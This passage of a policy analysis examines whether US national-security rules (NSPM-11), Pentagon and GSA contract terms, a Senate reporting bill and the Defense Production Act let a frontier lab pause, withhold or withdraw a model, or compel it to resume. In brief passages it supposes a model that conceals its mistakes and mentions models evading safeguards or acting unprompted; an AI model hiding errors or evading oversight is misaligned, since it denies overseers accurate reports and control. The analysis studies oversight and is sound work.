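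#### Systems the government can control

The same part of the memorandum gives agencies a reason to accept some withdrawals, because they must assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives", and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A misaligned model falls short of the steerability requirement almost by definition, and if its users cannot correct it, it also falls short of the controllability requirement.

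How far this helps a lab depends on how officials read "designed to be". If a model was designed to be steerable but turned out not to be, an agency could still say that it had met the requirement. Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz each assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the stricter view that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong". If he is right, an agency faced with evidence of misalignment should disconnect the model on its own initiative, and a lab's request to withdraw it would be welcome.

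If a lab and an agency disagree about the danger, the agency decides whether the model keeps running. The lab usually knows more about how its model works, while the agency knows more about what would happen to an operation without it. NSPM-11 has no procedure for settling such a disagreement. The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" covers technical malfunctions, but no operative clause uses the term.

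#### Losing the contract

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. They can do so for default, meaning the contractor failed in its duties, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers work a company does as a subcontractor.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026), a Bloomberg report, includes firms that try to cut off access without approval. Both summaries make the rule sound a little harsher than it is. Because the rule uses the words "repeatedly" and "pattern", one withdrawal over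 a serious fault would be poor grounds for termination, particularly if the lab had warned the agency first. A lab that withdrew its product every few months would be at greater risk.

On the scale from support to override, termination is commercial punishment. The Star notes that Trump also did not order agencies to designate such companies as supply-chain risks, the harsher step that the Pentagon had already taken against Anthropic. Neither measure can bring back a withdrawn model.

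An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year to keep working with a company it would otherwise have to drop. Acceptable reasons include operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Waivers under Biden's framework were expressly renewable, while NSPM-11 does not mention renewal. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* describes the provision as fitting the NSA's use of Mythos. That case suggests that officials will look for a way to keep using a model that is good enough, even if they are punishing the company that makes it. But a waiver lifts only the government's own ban, so if the lab had withdrawn the model, the agency would still have to persuade the lab to resume supplying it.

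#### More than one supplier

Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Agencies must now use "diverse suppliers", large and small, and bring in the best models from several of them. The Star reports that Anthropic had been the only vendor approved for classified military use until recently. The White House says in its fact sheet that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

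NSPM-11's support for using multiple suppliers is probably the provision that does the most to make agencies tolerate a pause by one lab. An agency with eight suppliers can buy from the others while one spends two months on a safety problem. Having other suppliers helps less when one lab's model is much better than the rest at something the agency needs, as the NSA's attachment to Mythos shows.

Having eight contracts would hardly help an agency in a coordinated slowdown. If the leading labs all stopped at the same point, the agency would have eight models of about the same age. Trump also allowed agencies to adapt open-source models, and to develop their own where security or the mission ruled out a commercial product. Nguyen doubts that the government could catch up with the labs this way. He describes frontier AI as a technology the US government "did not design, cannot replicate, and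 cannot easily walk away from".

### Whether a lab has to train the next model

NSPM-11 can be read as conflicting with a withdrawal but leaving a lab free to delay training. The public text largely supports this reading. Its instructions all go to agencies or officials, and none concerns training runs at private labs. The rule against disabling a system presupposes that the system exists and is in use.

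An official who objected to a training delay could cite the opening of the policy section, where Trump promised to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications". The official might argue that repeated delays slow development and so form a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the policy. This argument seems strained, because the promise describes what the administration will do, and the instructions that follow it are about buying, adapting, testing and properly using AI. Even if the argument succeeded, the penalty would be to cancel the lab's contracts, so the agency would lose the lab's current models because a future one was late.

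Trump also offered help that could shorten some delays. He gave the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the companies' technology from theft, including by distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, help vet staff and improve the security of data centers. Companies could decline, but a lab that had delayed training to secure its weights could ask for this help.

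The January strategy would put more market pressure on a paused lab than NSPM-11 would. A department that wants the "latest and greatest" models will gradually shift to whichever lab keeps releasing them. This might persuade a lab to end a training delay early, but every customer who prefers newer models exerts the same sort of pressure.

The public text supports only limited conclusions. Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain instructions about suppliers. Like Biden in NSM-25, he also left agencies' existing legal authority unchanged, so an official who wanted to force a lab to resume training would need authority from another law.

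The conflict over withdrawals is real, but its strength depends on the contracts. NSPM-11 tells agencies what to obtain from their suppliers, and a company becomes bound when it signs. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reported that the directive "strips vendors of the ability to disable deployed systems", which describes the goal. A lab whose existing contract allowed it to suspend service would have kept that right until the agency renegotiated or ended the contract.

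### Critics and defenders of NSPM-11

The administration presented NSPM-11 mainly as a matter of reliability. In its fact sheet, the White House argued that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and that reliance on a single vendor had left American forces exposed. It said soldiers should have the most advanced AI and be able to count on it "when it matters most". It also called civil liberties "non-negotiable" and said commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how they use the technology.

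The argument about reliability is fair. A commander who plans an operation around a system has good reason to object if a company can switch it off partway through, whatever the company's motives. The argument is less convincing if the system has become unreliable, because continued access to a misaligned model may be worse for the operation than losing it.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 offers no replacement for Biden's framework of banned and high-impact AI uses, and that the memorandum's references to the rights of "American citizens" leave out noncitizens whom the law also protects.

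EPIC is concerned about rights, but the loss of the framework also matters for a pause, because a lab that wanted to withdraw a faulty model could have cited Biden's rule against using high-impact systems that failed their tests. Trump did order officials to write a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with standard methods for testing, so EPIC's criticism is accurate about the memorandum itself but may not apply to the rules agencies end up with. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Trump kept Biden's language on human accountability but dropped his "multi-layered pre-deployment review requirements".

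Other responses to NSPM-11 were more favorable. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the memorandum on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Klare reads the memorandum, together with Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, as a turn toward caution after the hands-off approach of 2025, and he cites the memorandum's requirement for "rigorous" testing. This testing takes place before and during government use and could lead an agency to reject a model, but the memorandum does not call for labs to slow down while the tests are under way.

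Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden policies, sees "more continuity than change" between the two memoranda. He is more doubtful that anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that he also saw no dramatic break and that the memorandum emphasized the right things about testing and control. But he warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren was demanding hearings on whether the rush left Americans exposed.

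Some of this depends on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which NSPM-11 required Hegseth to rewrite within 90 days. The 2023 version calls for weapons that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to ABC News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Shanahan expected technology companies to watch the revision closely. If the new version were much looser, a lab might think its model was unsafe for the military's intended uses and try to withdraw it.

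The contracts will matter more than NSPM-11 itself. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum guides the officials who negotiate with companies, "but it depends on the contract you write". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thought the government clearly wanted to be able to drop a contractor more easily, but she was still waiting to see what that would look like in a contract clause.

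## What defense agreements with frontier labs require

The Pentagon and the frontier labs have published very little of the contract language that would determine how far a lab could pause. OpenAI has released parts of its agreement, and journalists have described parts of Google's, citing anonymous sources. The public terms mostly cover how the military may use a model it already has, and none requires a lab to train a new one.

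### The 2025 awards

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes of frontier AI for office work and combat. A month later the department's AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, apparently including OpenAI's June contract. According to CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out chains of tasks largely by themselves.

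A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, shows that by the end of March 2026 the amount committed had grown by one dollar and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027.

The four award ceilings total $800 million. Frontier labs raised over $120 billion in 2025 alone, according to the Pentagon AI chief's testimony to a House subcommittee (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Threatening to withhold money from these awards would therefore do little to make a paused lab resume sooner.

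OpenAI's award is an "other transaction" agreement, a kind of contract exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. The two sides negotiate many of the terms, including how either can end the agreement. Stanley said his office could now make such awards in as little as 45 days, where they once took years.

This speed may have a drawback. Tillipman (2026) called the wider practice of regulating military AI through contracts "flexible yet profoundly inadequate" in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. In a related law paper, Tillipman (2026) concluded that the government fails to secure adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys AI this way. If she is right, the Pentagon might have no contractual right to see the test results that led a lab to pause.

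### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the department's first AI platform for all its staff, opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reported that staff could use it to write documents and do research, and that it could handle sensitive but unclassified information. Days earlier, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had complained that his department of three million people was "vastly under-utilizing AI", according to Nextgov's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says*.

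More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil by May 1, 2026, and almost 1.7 million had by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, the platform had drawn more than two million users in a single week, about two-thirds of the department (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

The earlier figures are rough. On May 1 the Pentagon said users had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of AI agents, but two weeks later Stanley told Congress there were over 60,000 and put the number of users at 1.2 million.

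The number of users is also a poor guide to how much harm withdrawing a model would do. Someone drafting a memo on GenAI.mil can switch to another model or write it unaided. Maven has only about 50,000 users, but Stanley testified that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. Losing a model that Maven relied on during a campaign would probably matter more to commanders than losing one on GenAI.mil for a week.

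### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

The labs' next agreements covered classified work. xAI reached one in February 2026. OpenAI followed on February 27, hours after Altman told his staff about the talks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). Anthropic's agreement was breaking down that week. Google signed one in late April.

The eight companies in the Pentagon's May 1 announcement were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Nvidia. They would put their technology on Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 networks hold information classified up to secret and Level 7 networks hold highly restricted data.

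The Department of War's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, promises to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. But only three of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, are among the main frontier labs. The others mostly sell chips or cloud computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model by July. If one of the three labs paused, the military would have only two obvious replacements at the frontier.

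The Pentagon also wants to be able to train models itself. Stanley described plans for national computing centers of at least 100 megawatts that could train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. Such centers could eventually make the department less dependent on the labs, though it would also need people who know how to build a frontier model.

### What is public about the terms

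Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth in July for the full text of all eight agreements. Warren (2026) complained that the department had given no details of the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use". She also asked whether the eight companies had signed identical terms, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February.

The fullest public account is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes several clauses. OpenAI chose what to quote, and it had an interest in showing that it had kept its safeguards. Less is certain about Google's agreement. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* says that the full details are classified and that an anonymous source described the terms to The Information, a technology news site.

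| Term | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, by press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Any lawful government purpose |
| Safety settings | OpenAI has full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| Delivery date for new models | Not public | Not public |
| Withdrawal by the company | Not public | Not public |
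| Ending the agreement | OpenAI can terminate if the government breaks the terms | Not public |

#### Any lawful use

OpenAI's agreement lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Google gave up any "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

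Like the wording Hegseth ordered in January, these clauses cover how a model is used, not whether the lab must keep supplying it. The reported wording is about decisions, although a government lawyer could argue that switching off a model in the middle of an operation amounts to a veto.

The General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency that buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed something closer to a duty to supply in a standard AI clause it drafted in March 2026. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's own policies. GSA dropped both provisions in June. The Pentagon may have kept something similar in the standard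 "any lawful use" language that Hegseth ordered in January. LexBlog noted that the text was not public at the time of the order.

#### Delivery of new models

Hegseth's 30-day deadline is an instruction to his own officials. OpenAI's published clauses contain no delivery date, and the press accounts of Google's agreement do not mention one, so it is unclear whether either company is contractually required to meet the deadline.

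#### Changing a model or switching it off

OpenAI delivers its models only through the cloud. It runs layered controls that it calls a safety stack, including programs called classifiers that check how people are using the model. OpenAI can update these classifiers, and it says it will not deploy a model without safeguards. Employees with security clearances, including safety researchers, work with the government on the system.

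This gives OpenAI practical power that does not depend on a written veto. Tillipman argues that OpenAI's control of the cloud deployment and safety systems may constrain the Pentagon more than the contractual limits Anthropic wanted. But OpenAI does not say whose servers hold the model's weights, which would affect whether it could turn the model off by itself.

Google may have less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the company agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

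#### Ending an agreement

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government violated the terms, but it does not mention a right to do so if its own model proved dangerous. The Pentagon's termination rights are not public.

GSA's final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, does not govern the Pentagon's agreements but offers a comparison. The government can suspend use of a model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). A contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or performance, but Will mentions no need for approval. If the government ends an order because the contractor is at fault, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of that order. An earlier draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before such a termination, according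 to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### A lab finds its newest model unsafe

Suppose a lab has a defense agreement with the same terms that OpenAI published. One of the lab's models runs on a classified military network. The lab plans to release a better model on March 1 and start training a third in April. In February, testers discover that the better model conceals its mistakes, and cannot find out why.

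Postponing the April training run would not break any of the published terms. The military would still have the model it was using, and no delivery deadline can apply to a model that does not exist. The delay could cause problems under a separate prototype agreement if the lab had promised work that needed the third model. Even then, the one-year extension of OpenAI's award suggests that the Pentagon can tolerate a late prototype, though the procurement record does not include a reason for the extension.

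The lab could also hold back the better model. If it withholds the model from everyone until May 1, the Pentagon's 30-day target moves from March 31 to May 31. If it releases the model to the public on March 1 but withholds it from the military until May 1 because of concerns specific to military use, it misses the target by 31 days. The lab could lose the next contract as a result, but the published terms do not make the delay a breach, and the lab could point to its discretion over safeguards.

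The NSA would have an even weaker claim to the model. OpenAI says its agreement does not cover the department's intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement to use its services.

If the lab finds the same fault in the model on the secret network, it could first tighten its classifiers so that the model refuses the riskiest tasks. The lab's discretion over the safety stack appears to allow this. Its researchers with security clearances could then show officials the evidence and ask them to stop using the model. OpenAI also expected the Pentagon to convene a working group of labs, cloud providers and officials, where a lab could raise such a problem.

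If officials refused, the lab could argue that relying on a model known to hide mistakes violates the requirement to follow "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which would give it grounds to terminate. The Pentagon could reply that the same clause mentions operational requirements, and that its commanders judge those. The lab's argument is reasonable but untested, and pursuing it would take time the lab might not have.

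The lab might then switch the model off anyway, if it had the technical means. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prevent this, so an agreement revised after June 2026 may forbid it. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, which would not turn the model back on. To make the lab resume service, the government would probably need a compulsory order under a law such as the Defense Production Act.

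Even the first step could fail under Google's reported terms, because the government could ask Google to loosen settings that the company had just tightened.

### A Senate bill on reporting

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require some AI companies to give the Pentagon much more information. It would apply to companies with AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights and any past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without prompting. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

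Companies would also have 72 hours to report a security incident such as the theft of weights. They would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding the issue to be material. If the lab in the example reached that conclusion on February 10, it would have to tell the Pentagon by February 17, well before the planned release. As Vincent describes it, the bill would not require the lab to stop or to continue.

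Early reporting would probably make a pause easier for the Pentagon to accept, since officials would learn about the danger before they lost access. It could also make some labs less willing to look for faults, or slower to call them material. The $100 million threshold could be awkward to apply, because OpenAI's 2025 award would meet it if measured by its announced ceiling but fall far short if measured by the money committed.

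The bill remains a proposal. On June 2, Gillibrand had introduced a broader one, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which went to the Armed Services Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 4656*, 2026). It contained the same 72-hour and seven-day limits, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). A House amendment drafted that month proposed voluntary guidance on insider threats (House Rules Committee, 2026). Banks has also worked on similar reporting rules for the annual defense bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. His main concern is spying, particularly by Chinese nationals working in American labs, rather than misalignment.

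### What the Pentagon expects

The Pentagon expects its suppliers to leave decisions about lawful use to the government and to deliver new models soon after the public gets them. Nothing public suggests it expects a say in when a lab trains its next model. A secret clause could give it one, but that seems unlikely because such a clause would commit a company to a huge and uncertain research project in return for awards that are small by industry standards.

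The agreements are less reassuring for a lab that wants to withdraw a model. OpenAI's terms show that in February 2026 the Pentagon would accept a supplier that controlled its own safeguards. Google's reported terms two months later gave the government more control, and NSPM-11 called for still more in June. Two agreements are too few to establish a trend, and the companies may have bargained differently. But in new agreements, the Pentagon will probably resist any clause that lets a lab switch off a model on its own judgment.

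## Legal powers that could force a company to resume

To force a lab to end a pause, an agency would need a law that let it give orders to a private company. The most likely one is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, writes that the act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control".

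*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) lists the act among the most promising sources of federal power over frontier labs, along with export rules, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. But the paper is about overseeing labs, which mostly means restricting them, and many laws that let the government restrict a company do not let it compel the company to act.

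### Whether the act is in force

Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and Congress has since renewed them for only months at a time. Trump signed the latest renewal on September 2, 2026, as part of a stopgap funding law that passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date from September 30 to December 11. As of early December 2026, these powers are in force but will lapse within days unless Congress extends them again.

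During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts or add a rating to an existing contract, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. An agency with no such contract could not use these orders against a paused lab until Congress ended the lapse.

Congress may also narrow the Defense Production Act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would allow orders under Title I, the part of the act that can compel companies, only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the Senate had no matching bill as of August. Under the bill, a president could still declare an emergency over AI, but would have to do so publicly.

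### Title I: priority orders and compelled contracts

The simplest power in Title I is the priority order. A government buyer puts a rating on its order, and the supplier must fill that order before any unrated one. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls this "queue-jumping" in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). He regards the power as well established because agencies regularly use it for defense purchases, including software.

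Priority orders are poorly suited to a pause. They determine which customer a company serves first, which doesn't matter if a lab has stopped serving everyone. A priority rating would help an agency only if the lab still ran the model for some customers, or if it was short of computers and had put the military behind commercial users.

Title I also lets the president require any company he finds capable of the work to accept and perform a contract. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, officials used the allocation power to ration metals such as aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Otherwise presidents have barely used it, according to James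 Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whose work Rozenshtein cites. Courts have had few chances to define its limits.

The word "facilities" could matter a great deal if a pause in training left a large computing cluster idle, because the president might try to allocate the cluster to a rival lab. That would partly get around the pause without forcing anyone at the first lab to train a model.

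Another limit on Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires this finding only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, so an order to one lab for one military model would probably not need it.

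#### When a supplier may refuse

A company that receives a rated order has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject it, depending on the rating. Under the Commerce Department's regulation, it may reject the order if:

- the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform; or
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has not sold any in the past two years.

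A company that cannot deliver by the requested date must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. The Commerce Department can override the three listed grounds by directing the company to accept the order. Willfully disobeying a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine would be negligible for a frontier lab, but the prison term might worry its executives.

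A lab that has withdrawn a model would struggle to use these grounds, because it was supplying that model until recently. But it could argue that its regular terms let it suspend an unsafe service.

A lab that lets only its own staff use a finished model can claim that the model is purely for its own use. It loses that claim once it gives paying customers early access, as it might do to help them fix their software. A cautious limited release could therefore leave the lab in a weaker legal position than no release.

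A lab that delays training can most easily refuse an order for the model, because the model does not exist yet and so the lab does not supply it. If the Commerce Department overrode that refusal, the lab could still truthfully say that it could not deliver the model for many months.

### Title III: money

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production for national defense. In October 2026 the Energy Department used the act to put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The money came from a $1 billion fund that Republicans created in 2025. This spending shows that the administration is willing to use the act for goals well beyond weapons.

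A lab can turn down Title III money, and $1 billion is small compared with what frontier labs raise from investors. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million also normally need an act of Congress. Title III would be more useful for encouraging a competitor to fill a gap, or for helping a paused lab pay for the security work it had paused to do.

### Title VII: information and voluntary agreements

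Title VII lets the president demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when needed to carry out the act. Biden's 2023 reporting duty rested on this power. An agency could use it to find out why a lab had paused, what its tests had found and when it expected to resume. Of the act's compulsory powers, this one applies most easily to all four kinds of pause, because a lab that has stopped training still has records. Using it would not end the pause, and officials who saw the evidence might decide they agreed with the pause.

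The same title could help labs slow down together. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense. The provision on these agreements is one of the few that never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) shows. The president would first have to find a direct threat to national defense, so the labs could use this route only if his administration supported the slowdown.

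### Laws that forbid or punish

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, once he declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. It is the usual basis for sanctions. The president can also "direct and compel" dealings in such property, but an American lab training a model in an American data center bears little resemblance to that. A government lawyer might argue that the lab's foreign investors bring it under the statute, but the argument would be weak.

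An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded that courts would probably not let the president use this law or the Communications Act of 1934 to make companies submit models for review, a smaller demand than making them resume development. The Communications Act lets the president close or take control of certain communications equipment in a war or emergency. Even if he could apply it to a lab's computers, controlling the computers would not make researchers train a model on them.

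Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. The June 2026 restriction on foreign access to Mythos was similar in that it limited whom a company could supply. An official could pressure a paused lab by delaying licenses for its other products. The lab would lose foreign sales, but the export rules would not require it to resume.

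Two main statutes let the government exclude suppliers from its supply chain. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of contracts for sensitive military systems. The law firm Jones Walker identifies it as a basis for the designation of Anthropic and calls the result "a procurement blacklist". The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets civilian and defense agencies exclude suppliers or remove their products from government systems. The company ordinarily receives notice, and it can challenge the decision in court.

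Congress wrote both supply-chain exclusion statutes with sabotage in mind. The Pentagon's statute defines supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might subvert a system to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. A lab that openly turns off a faulty model does disrupt a system, but calling the lab an adversary would require a much looser reading of the word. Exclusion also only stops the government from buying, so it would not force a lab to resume work.

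Rozenshtein points out that excluding a lab is also hard to reconcile with compelling it under the Defense Production Act, because officials would have to argue both that its product is too dangerous to rely on and that the military cannot do without it. A judge who saw both claims about the same model would have reason to doubt at least one of them.

### The steel seizure case

A president who could not find a suitable statute might claim that his constitutional powers were enough. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The owners sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

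Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Being commander in chief did not allow Truman to seize private property to keep production going at home.

Courts now rely more on the separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against what Congress wants. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected, in 1947, giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes.

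Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952) closely resembles an attempt to seize a paused lab. Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, when nearly every weapon required steel, and the Supreme Court still ruled against him. A president worried about falling behind China would face a less immediate emergency and, if the company had delayed training, would be trying to secure a product that did not yet exist.

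Truman also chose not to use Title II of the Defense Production Act, which then allowed the government to requisition property. His lawyers told the Court that its procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, so the act now gives a president less power to seize a company's property than it gave Truman.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president place compulsory orders for "articles or materials" and take over the plant of a company that refuses. But it covers goods whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work, which hardly describes a model that a lab sells to the public.

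### How the powers apply to each kind of pause

| Power | Training delay | Release hold | Withdrawal | Coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Title I) | No model to deliver | Helps only if the lab already has customers for the model | Helps only if the lab still serves others | Same limits for each lab |
| Compelled contract or allocation (Title I) | Doubtful for a new model; might reach idle computers | Arguable, since the model exists | The government's best case | Doubtful for new models; no rival to take over idle computers |
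| Financial support (Title III) | Can pay a rival or fund security work | Can offer to buy early access | Can pay for a replacement | Can fund a lab outside the agreement |
| Information and agreements (Title VII) | Can demand plans and reasons | Can demand test results | Can demand evidence of the fault | Can demand information or protect an approved agreement |
| Emergency economic powers | Cannot realistically compel training | Can block foreign dealings | Can block foreign dealings | Can block foreign dealings |
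| Export controls | Can restrict the lab's current products | Can restrict any later foreign release | Cannot restore service | Can restrict the labs' current products |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Punishes the lab and costs agencies its current models | Same | Makes the loss of the model official | Could cost agencies several suppliers |
| Seizure without a statute | *Youngstown* stands in the way | *Youngstown* stands in the way | *Youngstown* stands in the way | *Youngstown* stands in the way |

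### Ordering a model that does not exist

Under *Youngstown*, the president's authority to order a company to train a new model depends on the wording of Title I. His authority is strongest if Title I covers such an order, because he then acts with the backing of Congress. Otherwise he is close to the position of Truman, who lacked that backing.

The government's case gets harder the less finished the model is. A withdrawn model is a product the lab has already sold, while a model on hold exists but the lab may never have sold it. If a lab stopped a training run halfway, an order to finish it would at least concern something partly built, with a known design. An order to start the next run would require research whose result nobody can specify in advance.

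#### The government's argument

A government lawyer would probably start with the act's definition of "services," which, as Rozenshtein points out, includes the development of a critical technology item. Title I lets the president allocate services and require companies to accept contracts. Training a frontier model is a way of developing technology. The lab has the staff and computers, so the president could find it "capable" of the work even though it would rather wait.

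Agencies have read the Defense Production Act broadly before. Baker writes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can require companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. He also argues in CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* that the act's application to AI "can be substantial".

In March 2020, during the pandemic, Trump invoked the act to require General Motors, a carmaker, to accept a contract for ventilators. But the company had already agreed to build them with a firm that had a working design, and it did not challenge the order in court. The case shows that a president will order a company to make a product it has never made before, though ordering it to invent one would go further.

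#### The lab's argument

Baker doubts the agencies' broad reading, although he thinks the act matters for AI. He argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily make, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The act contains no such clear statement. The regulation that lets a company refuse an order for something it does not supply also supports his view.

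The major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a vast new power in unclear wording, also helps the lab. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. But he acknowledges that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to direct the economy, so a court would not be surprised to find some compulsion in it. The doctrine would be strongest against demands that go furthest beyond the act's ordinary use.

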